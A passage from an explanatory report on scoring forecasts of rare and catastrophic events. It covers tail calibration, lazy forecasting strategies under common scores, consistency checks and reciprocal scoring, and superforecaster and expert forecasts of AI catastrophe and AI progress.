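The scores discussed so far cover extremes up to a stated level. A planner may also want to know how the tail behaves beyond any level in the data, for example whether expected harm is finite. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that expected scores are unsuitable for assessing this under any proper scoring rule.

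Their proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. A forecaster reports G with a small share λ of F mixed in:

(1 − λ)G + λF.

Far enough out, F's heavier tail dominates the mixture however small λ is, so the forecast has the wrong kind of tail. But because the scoring rule is proper, the forecast's expected score can be worse than a perfect forecast's by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, which is the amount by which F's expected score would be better than G's if F were true. The forecaster can therefore get as close to a perfect expected score as they like by making λ small enough.

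For example, suppose the forecaster mixes into the true distribution one part in a million of a Pareto distribution with α below 1, the kind of tail that Taleb and colleagues propose for wars and pandemics. The mixture's density is never less than 0.999999 times the true density, so the expected log score worsens by at most about 0.000001. But the forecast's expected harm goes from finite to infinite.

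Asking forecasters for a single number that describes the tail does not help either. The extreme value index, for instance, measures how heavy a tail is, and a mixture of two heavy-tailed distributions has the index of the heavier one. A scoring rule that always gave the correct index the best expected score would have to favour the heavier index for every mixture, however small the heavier share. But as that share shrinks to zero, expected scores approach those for the lighter distribution, where the lighter index must score best. For a small enough share, the lighter index would therefore still score better despite being wrong, so no such rule exists.

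Evaluators can still score many useful forecasts of extremes despite the theorem. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that evaluators can score forecasts of a high quantile, such as the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded. Evaluators can also score the average loss beyond that quantile if the forecaster states both numbers. They can score yes-or-no questions about a stated level of harm too, although the difference in expected score between an honest forecast and a forecast of zero shrinks with the square of the probability.

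#### Checking the tail for calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that combining several scoring rules does not avoid the theorem, and propose a separate check on forecasts of extremes. It has two parts:

- **Occurrence.** Count how many outcomes exceeded a high level t, and divide by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. The ratio should be close to 1. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to events that happen 2% of the time has a ratio of 20.
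- **Severity.** For each outcome y above t, calculate (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), which locates the outcome within the part of the forecast above t. These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 1, the extremes were worse than forecast.

Allen and colleagues applied the check to 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 European weather stations. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model, so they gave no chance to more rain than the wettest run produced. Allen and colleagues corrected these forecasts in two ways, using a logistic distribution and a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, but its tail was much too thin. At levels of 10 and 15 millimetres, it clearly failed the tests for both occurrence and severity, while the version designed for extremes came close to passing. An evaluator who compared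 only the average CRPS would have chosen the forecast that understated the risk of heavy rain.

This check also needs observed events. The 15-millimetre level was roughly the 99.5th percentile of past measurements, or about 400 exceedances in a dataset of that size. A constant base-rate forecast can pass the check too, so Allen and colleagues suggest repeating it within groups of similar cases, where a constant forecast fails if some groups are at more risk than others.

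Once evaluators can measure tail calibration, designers can train for it. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three kinds of model on UK wind speeds, from a simple formula to a neural network that generates whole distributions. With ordinary training, none of them, including the most flexible, gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a weighted score or a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training objective improved calibration for extreme winds but worsened it for ordinary winds. A designer with an imperfect model may therefore have to choose between improving forecasts of extreme events and improving forecasts of ordinary ones.

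### Lazy strategies under other measures

An example with 1,000 invented questions, each about a different event, can help compare other ways of grading forecasts of rare events. Twenty of the events happen. An informed forecaster gives 100 riskier cases a 10% chance each and the other 900 a 1.1% chance each. Ten events happen in each group, so these forecasts are calibrated. Each of the other three forecasters gives every question the same probability.

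| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Brier skill score | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | Betting profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.139 | −1.8% | 0 | $10 |
| Always 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 0% | 0 | $10 |
| Always 50% | 0.2500 | 0.693 | −1,176% | 0 | −$10 |
| Informed | 0.0189 | 0.087 | 3.6% | 0.41 | $24 |

Lower is better for the Brier and log scores, and higher is better for the rest. The warning measure counts any forecast of 5% or more as a warning. For the last column, the market prices Yes at 3 cents on every question, and each forecaster buys one $1 contract per question on whichever side they consider underpriced.

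#### The log score

The log score deters forecasts of 0% because the penalty is infinite if the event happens, but forecasters can say 0.1% instead, and they have a reason to raise small probabilities when in doubt. For an event with a 2% chance, saying 0.1% worsens the expected score by 0.041, whereas saying 5% worsens it by only 0.012, so a forecaster who is unsure which mistake they are making will tend to choose the higher number. Because the penalty has no limit, a few events can also decide a whole comparison, which Serafini and colleagues mention as a known problem in grading earthquake forecasts.

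#### Skill scores

A skill score measures improvement over a constant forecast at the base rate b. For the Brier score it is

1 − (Brier score) / (b(1 − b)).

The skill score removes the credit that a status-quo forecaster gets merely because events are rare. The forecaster who always says 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.02, which looks impressive, but a negative skill score.

The informed forecaster's forecasts are far more useful to someone who would act at 5% than the Brier skill score of 3.6% suggests. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that, for a calibrated forecaster who makes the best use of the available information, this score equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, averaged over all the thresholds at which someone might act. For the informed forecaster, the difference is 0.41 at thresholds between 1.1% and 10%. It is 0 at all other thresholds, where the forecasts would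 lead someone to act always or never. The average is only 3.6% because the forecasts are useful over less than a tenth of the full range.

Forecasters can earn a positive skill score just by sorting questions into types. If half the questions have a 2% chance and half are coin tosses, the overall base rate is 26%. A forecaster who says 2% for the first type and 50% for the second gets a skill score of 30% without knowing anything else about the individual cases. Using a separate base rate for each type prevents this, but if no events of one type happen, its observed base rate is zero and the formula divides by zero.

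#### Hits and false alarms

Meteorologists often grade warnings by the share of events that had a warning (the hit rate) and the share of occasions without an event that had one (the false-alarm rate). Peirce's measure subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. It gives a score of 0, meaning no skill, both to a forecaster who always warns and to one who never does.

Scoring forecasts by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate also rewards very frequent warnings. Across N cases with base rate b, warning about a case with probability p adds p/(bN) to the expected hit rate and (1 − p)/((1 − b)N) to the expected false-alarm rate. The warning therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above b. If the base rate is 0.1%, the best strategy is to warn whenever the risk is even slightly above 0.1%, although almost a thousand warnings at that level of risk would be false for each correct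 one.

Another common measure divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, ignoring correct forecasts of no event. It penalises excessive warnings, but scores fall towards zero as events become rarer. Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.23. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, they would have scored 0.04 if tornadoes had been ten times rarer. Lerch and colleagues note that standard warning measures generally degenerate in this way, and that Ferro and Stephenson proposed alternatives in 2011 to address the problem.

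Medical researchers use a measure called net benefit, which makes the cost of a false alarm explicit. For someone who would act at a risk of τ, it is

(hits − false alarms × τ/(1 − τ)) / (number of cases).

By this measure, Finley's warnings beat both never warning and always warning for anyone whose threshold for acting was between 0.85% and 28%. A town that would take shelter at a 5% risk should have followed his warnings, though a town that would act only at 40% could have ignored them. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit ranks forecasts in the same way as the threshold losses behind the Brier score, but only at one threshold. A threshold far above the usual risk encourages forecasters never to warn, because that strategy is then hard to beat, and a threshold far below it encourages them always to warn for the same reason.

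#### Betting profit

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting an information advantage, such as market profits, for AI systems that do well on the usual scores. A forecaster who copies the market earns no profit, because someone who agrees with every price has no reason to trade. Always betting No also earns nothing on average when prices are fair.

Fixed bets, however, give no reward for getting the size of a small probability right. In the table, forecasts of 0.1% and 2% earn the same $10 because both fall below the market price of 3%, which acts as a single threshold, and so lead to the same purchases. Betting in proportion to belief does reward this accuracy. On each question, a bettor whose forecast is p puts a share p of all their money on Yes and 1 − p on No. At a market price of m, their money is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. Over the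 1,000 questions, one after another, the forecaster who says 2% ends with about seven times the starting sum, and the one who says 0.1% loses practically everything. The logarithm of a bettor's growth is the difference between their log score and the market's. Tammet and colleagues show that a bettor's loss from imperfect forecasts is the log score's weighted sum of threshold losses.

Earthquake researchers have used a parimutuel score, in which forecasters put their stakes into a common pool and divide it in proportion to their winning stakes. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is in general not proper, and that the direction of the distortion depends on the other forecasters' forecasts. For example, suppose three forecasters each stake 1 on an event with a 2% chance, dividing it between Yes and No according to their forecasts, and two of them say 5%. Because those two overstate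 the risk, the third expects to gain more from a status-quo forecast of 0% (0.014) than from an honest forecast of 2% (0.010).

Even with fair rules, seeking profit can encourage forecasters to act like an insurer who ignores the largest risk. Suppose 50 markets will all resolve Yes if a single shock occurs and No otherwise. The shock has a 4% chance, but every market prices Yes at 3 cents. Someone who buys No in every market has a 96% chance of gaining $1.50 and a 4% chance of losing $48.50. They lose 50 cents on average, but will usually win all 50 bets.

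## What can be tested when the event itself almost never happens?

Every score described so far needs some of the rare events to happen. Even with the best weighting, it takes about 196 independent questions to distinguish an honest forecast of 2% from a forecast of zero, and there may be only one question a year about a given catastrophe. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that arrives sooner, such as whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other or match those of other skilled forecasters. A forecaster's record on earlier milestones and on other kinds of rare event can also help.

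### Do the probabilities fit together?

If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong, and we can tell before the result is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures such errors by treating forecasts as prices. In this scheme, a trader who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p′ gains ln(p′/p₀) dollars if the statement proves true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p₀)) if it proves false, where a negative number is a loss. The inconsistency score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, which is zero if the forecasts are consistent.

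Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a new virus will spread between people next year, a 10% chance that such a virus would kill over a million, and a 0.1% chance that both will happen (the numbers are invented). The first two forecasts imply 2% for the third. Writing a for the implied 2% and b for the stated 0.1%, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln( √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) ) = 0.0122,

or 1.2 cents. The table shows the trader's gains and losses in cents. The second bet is void if no virus spreads.

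| Question | Forecast | Trader's price | No virus spreads | Virus spreads, fewer deaths | Virus spreads, over a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a virus spread? | 20% | 18.7% | +1.57 | −6.54 | −6.54 |
| If so, over a million deaths? | 10% | 2.4% | 0 | +8.11 | −142.64 |
| Will both happen? | 0.1% | 0.45% | −0.35 | −0.35 | +150.40 |
| Total | | | +1.22 | +1.22 | +1.22 |

The check does not show which of the three forecasts is wrong. If 2% was right, the trader's compromise of 0.45% was still far too low.

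Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing when the profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly the profit from giving the two parties 50% and 60% chances. This threshold is lenient for rare events. In the virus example, a direct forecast of 0.2% would pass, although it is a tenth of what the forecaster's other answers imply. When those answers imply less than about 1%, even a direct forecast of zero passes.

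A thorough status-quo forecaster does not need the leniency, because giving 0% to both the virus and the million deaths is consistent, however deadly they say the virus would be if it spread. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) makes the general point with a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd, but no trader could guarantee a profit against it.

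A check can catch a forecaster who says "0% for everything rare" only if it connects rare events to something likely. One of the 100 cardinals must become pope, so giving each of them 0% is inconsistent. Similarly, if 50 independent events each have a 2% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one happens. A forecaster who gives each event 0% must also give 0% to at least one of them happening, and that forecast will probably be wrong. Neither check works for a single catastrophe that can't be grouped with other rare events in this way.

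#### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues measured the correlation between the inconsistency of 12 to 14 AI forecasters and their Brier scores on resolved questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Metaculus and Manifold questions | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts, as in the virus example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
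| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded questions get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation reflects general ability. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, not far below the correlations for the combined checks. A second consistency measure, based on statistical tests, had higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

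Andrews and Sarkar found closer agreement among 15 more recent models, which forecast the next day's return on individual shares. The rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency also separated the models much more clearly. Guaranteed profits ranged from $0.002 to $0.199 per dollar staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Neither study shows that consistency predicts accuracy on rare events. Such events barely affect an average Brier score, so the score could correlate strongly with consistency even if a model's smallest probabilities were worthless. The least likely outcomes in the 15-model comparison were moves of more than one standard deviation in a given direction, which have about a 16% chance under a normal distribution.

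Making forecasts consistent does not reliably make them accurate either. When Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the trader's prices, the model improved on the consistency check they had used, but not reliably on other checks or on its Brier score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on ForecastBench questions. Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile them also removed every inconsistency but made the score 4.0% worse. The paper's own method trained a model to revise forecasts after reading the forecaster's reasoning on related questions. It removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when the model was not given the reasoning. Because the training also rewarded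 accuracy on resolved questions, the improvement is not evidence that consistency alone helps.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's judgment in place of the missing outcome. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and grade each person on how close they come to the other group's median, so scoring can start once the forecasts are in. If the other group's median is 2%, a forecast of zero scores worse than a forecast of 2% on the first question, without waiting for 784 questions.

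Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested whether this incentive produces accurate forecasts. In June 2021 they randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked ten questions about quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices at the end of the month. The first group competed for prizes for accuracy, the second for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a draw in which accuracy did not matter. The table gives median errors on the study's standardised scale, where more negative numbers are better.

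| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Graded on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Graded on matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not graded | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly on central forecasts, and both beat the third. On the wider measure, people graded on outcomes did significantly better than those graded on matching the panel.

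The wider measure is of little use for judging forecasts of extremes, however, because it adds up the squared distances between the outcome and a person's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the paper's example, a forecast of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees has an error of 1,125 if the temperature turns out to be 75. Answering 80 for all five percentiles would give an error of 125. The measure therefore rewards leaving out the tails, and the experiment can't show whether reciprocal scoring encourages honest forecasts of them.

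A second study used the method on questions whose answers couldn't be checked. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Such close agreement doesn't rule out a large shared error. The teams also forecast total deaths, which could be checked, and their combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when the actual number was just under 379,000, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 people had died by late September.

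Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could also agree without doing any work. They imagine three people who forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. If all three say zero, or all three say 500 million, none of them gains by changing their answer. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious. Careful work is then the best strategy for everyone, provided that careful people reach the same answer.

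This addresses laziness but not shared conventions. Suppose most members of both groups privately give a catastrophe a 5% chance, but each believes that respectable forecasters say 0.5%. Everyone then reports 0.5% and gets a perfect score. Karger and colleagues argue that a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from colleagues with strong records. But those records come from questions that resolved, and the same people may still be biased about catastrophes. After the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only 15% on average.

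### Milestones and near misses

Some catastrophes can happen only after a much more common event. If a deadly pandemic first requires a new virus to spread between people, forecasters can be graded on whether one does. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existential risk offers only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". One reason is that correctly predicting whether a virus will spread doesn't show that a forecaster can judge how likely it is to cause a deadly pandemic once it does.

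Suppose a worried forecaster gives a pandemic a 2% chance and a sceptic gives it 0.2%, and we initially think they are equally likely to be right. If a virus starts spreading, how much we learn about who is right depends on which step towards a pandemic they disagree about.

| Disagreement about | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Chance the worried forecaster is right if a virus spreads | If none does |
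|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a virus will spread | 20% × 10% | 2% × 10% | 91% | 45% |
| How deadly it would be | 20% × 10% | 20% × 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 20% × 10% | 40% × 0.5% | 33% | 57% |

In the first row, the milestone is a good test. If the worried forecaster's numbers are right, about 79 independent questions of this kind would reliably distinguish the two forecasters by Brier score, compared with 968 questions about the pandemic itself. In the second row, the milestone can't be used to tell who is right, because both forecasters gave it the same probability.

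The third row is the most awkward because the sceptic gave a higher probability to the virus spreading than the worried forecaster did. If it spreads, that counts in the sceptic's favour, but the chance of a deadly pandemic, averaged over the two views, rises from 1.1% to 3.7%. A benchmark that graded only the milestone would therefore score the worried forecaster lower even though the danger had grown.

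Near misses can eventually test the second step too. In the second row, the worried forecaster expects one spreading virus in ten to become a disaster, and the sceptic expects one in a hundred. After ten viruses that spread without killing a million people, the chance that the worried forecaster is right falls from 50% to 28%.

Organisers therefore need to ask in advance for the probability of the milestone and for the probability of catastrophe with and without it. The answers show whether forecasters disagree about the milestone. They also allow a consistency check, since the overall probability of catastrophe has to be the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of the milestone. Karger and colleagues suggest also using reciprocal scoring when nobody agrees on which milestones matter, by asking forecasters to predict how informative other skilled forecasters will think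 a question is.

### Pooling rare events

An evaluator can also collect many different rare events, such as bankruptcies, coups and floods, until there are enough to score. But the total score can hide poor forecasts of one type of event. Suppose 700 of 784 questions are about bankruptcies and 84 are about wars, and each event has a 2% chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly gives every bankruptcy 2% but gives every war 0% keeps 89% of the expected lead over "always No" that a forecaster who gives 2% on every question would have. Scoring the war questions separately may not reveal the error either, because even if the wars are independent, there is an 18% chance that none of them happens.

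Common causes also make the pool smaller than it looks. A pandemic or financial crisis can bankrupt companies, bring down governments and interrupt trade in the same year. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take ρ = 0.01, which means that learning of one 2% event raises the chance of any other only to about 3%. A thousand questions are then worth 91, and no number of questions is worth more than 100. The 784 needed at 2% are out of reach within a single period.

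In their paper on evaluation pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over separate periods. This helps because each period brings a new set of causes. With a thousand questions per period and the same correlation, it would take nine periods to reach the equivalent of 784 independent questions. If each period lasts a year, developers will have replaced the model long before the test ends. Testing on past periods would be quicker, but the model's training data may include what happened in them.

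Separate periods also expose some gambles much better than others. A forecaster who bets everything on a different toss-up election in each of five periods has a 3% chance of winning all five bets. One who bets in each period against a global shock that has a 2% chance of occurring has a 90% chance of winning all five. Simulated worlds such as the strategy game in ForecastBench-Sim could supply as many independent periods as needed, but only for events in the simulation.

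### Scores by base rate

Benchmarks could reveal status-quo forecasting with little extra work by grouping questions according to how likely a Yes seemed beforehand, then publishing each group's scores next to those of "always No". An invented benchmark, for example, has 1,000 rare questions, of which 20 resolve Yes, and 1,000 toss-ups, of which 500 resolve Yes. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Forecaster | Rare questions | Toss-ups | Overall |
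|---|---|---|---|
| Always No | 0.0200 | 0.500 | 0.260 |
| A, who says 0% to everything rare | 0.0200 | 0.230 | 0.125 |
| B, who separates riskier cases from safer ones | 0.0189 | 0.235 | 0.127 |

A ranks first overall, but in the rare column only B improves on "always No". B's lead there is 1.8 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A benchmark should therefore print the number of events and the margin of error beside each score.

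The groups must be based on information available before the outcome, such as an early market price or the historical rate for a question template. Grouping by each forecaster's own probabilities would give every forecaster a different set of questions, and grouping by outcome would again give forecasters an incentive to predict disaster.

No benchmark described here appears to publish such a table. ForecastBench separates only market questions from dataset questions. The Brier Index of Kučinskas and colleagues uses a constant 50% forecast as its reference point, which is very easy to beat on rare events. On questions with a 2% base rate, always answering "No" would score 85.9 and always forecasting 2% would score 86.0.

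Li and colleagues come closer, because they report their comparison with a constant base-rate forecast separately by subject and by date. Scores varied more between subjects for the same model than they did between Claude models, so an average depends heavily on the mix of questions. But splitting questions by subject does not separate toss-ups from remote possibilities, because a subject such as politics contains both.

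Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, also object to publishing only aggregate scores. They propose recording in detail how each forecast was made, including the alternative futures a system considered and the probability it gave to each. In a test on 24 past events, generating such futures improved the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such a record could help show whether a system reached a 1% forecast by weighing alternatives or gave it by default, but it would not replace a breakdown of scores by base rate.

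Outsiders may not need to wait for the organisers, because Dominus re-scored 527 ForecastBench entries against market prices. Sorting the same questions by price would produce most of the table.

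## How much does a good forecasting record say about AI catastrophe?

Consistency checks, milestones and pooled events can show that someone forecasts well in general, but not that we should believe their forecasts about AI catastrophe. The most direct evidence on this comes from a tournament in which superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity answered the same questions.

### The 2022 tournament

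The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which grades people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts.

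The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction caused by AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
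| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probabilities for AI catastrophe by 2100 are about six times the superforecasters', and their probabilities for human extinction from AI are about eight times as high. Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

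The institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to its summary, the worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's review of them, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

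The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters', which measures how strongly each result favours the experts.

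| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Factor in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depend on the general pace of AI progress, so they may provide little more evidence than one result.

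The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, but on AI this made their forecasts more accurate.

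Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, and it did not beat the trend formula. So a participant could have earned a respectable record on these questions without knowing anything about the risks.

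The review also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The two could still be related, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill poorly, and poor measurement pulls any correlation towards zero. But so far the tournament gives no reason to think that more accurate participants estimate the risk as higher or lower than others do.

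### Ten quiet years

Most people who consult a forecaster's record on catastrophe will see only years in which none occurred. Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year and another gives it 2%. Over ten years these add up to 1% and 18%, so the two disagree widely about how dangerous the decade is. If nothing happens, the result favours whoever gave that outcome the higher probability, by a factor of

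0.999¹⁰ / 0.98¹⁰ = 0.990 / 0.817 = 1.21.

After ten years without the event, someone who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right should give the 0.1% forecaster only a 55% chance of being right. The table extends the calculation and applies it to the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe. The last column again starts from 50% and assumes that one of the two forecasts is right.

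| Forecasts compared | Quiet until | Factor favouring the lower forecast | Chance the lower forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 2% a year | year 10 | 1.21 | 55% |
| 0.1% and 2% a year | year 50 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.1% and 2% a year | year 100 | 6.8 | 87% |
| Superforecasters and AI experts | 2030 | 1.003 | 50.1% |
| Superforecasters and AI experts | 2050 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Superforecasters and AI experts | 2100 | 1.11 | 53% |
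| Sceptics and worried experts | 2100 | 1.25 | 56% |

It would take 156 years without a catastrophe to favour an annual probability of 0.1% over one of 2% by a factor of 20. The tournament's forecasts are even harder to tell apart, because the experts put most of the risk after 2030 and gave an 88% chance of no catastrophe this century. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe a total probability P by some date and none happens by then, that record can favour a rival by a factor of at most 1/(1 − P), even if the rival said zero. For the experts' 12%, the limit is 1.14.

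Years without a catastrophe count against people who expect one soon. Ten such years would favour a forecast of 0.1% a year over one of 20% a year by a factor of 9. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence in the other direction. One in the tenth year would favour a forecast of 2% a year over one of 0.1% a year by a factor of 17.

The Olympiad result alone favoured the experts by 3.7, more than the superforecasters could gain from a century without catastrophe. But it is evidence about how fast AI improves, which is a different question. People who argue about deferring to forecasters disagree on whether success or failure on that question carries over to forecasts of catastrophe.

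### Later forecasts of AI progress

The institute has since set up a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report its first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The participants were 339 experts from universities, industry and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Several of the panel's forecasts already look too cautious.

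| Question | Median forecast | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 by 2030 (asked in 2025) | experts 75% | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem (2025) | experts 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 (spring 2026) | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May |
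| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench (early 2026) | superforecasters 2028, experts 2030 | likely parity by July |

Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The table shows the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as reported in QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The task-length forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). An Anthropic model came close to the year-end forecasts while the survey was still open.

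This comparison is biased towards finding forecasts too low. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026, if AI has already reached the predicted level, but it can't prove too high until 2030. The panel also expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, which may prove too high.

Some forecasts that have come due were too bold. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

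#### A proof that may count as a No

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The panel's question about 2027 will still probably resolve No.

The question depends on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that Clay accepts a solution only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. On his reading, a Yes by the end of 2027 required a solution by the end of 2025, so he gave it a 2% chance. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. He gave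 weight to a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

If the answer is No, Mayland's 2% will get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, and someone who said 50% because they expected AI to produce a proof in time will get 0.25. Both could have held the same view of AI, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the doubters had understood it better.

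Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) instead requires that an AI system "operating independently" find a proof and that a journal publish it. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided much of the work on this proof, so it may not count there either.

#### Forecasting what the panel will say

The panel also forecast what share of panelists would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid in 2030, where "rapid" means that AI can match or surpass the best human minds and workers. For "rapid", the experts' average was 23% and the superforecasters' was 14%. The institute first described the experts' figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An answer of 23% could mean a 23% chance that every panelist will choose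 "rapid", or near certainty that about a quarter of them will.

Superforecasters have been revising their views faster than experts. Both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. The superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes, in which case their 2022 forecasts are weaker evidence of how they would judge AI today.

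### Reasons to defer to forecasters

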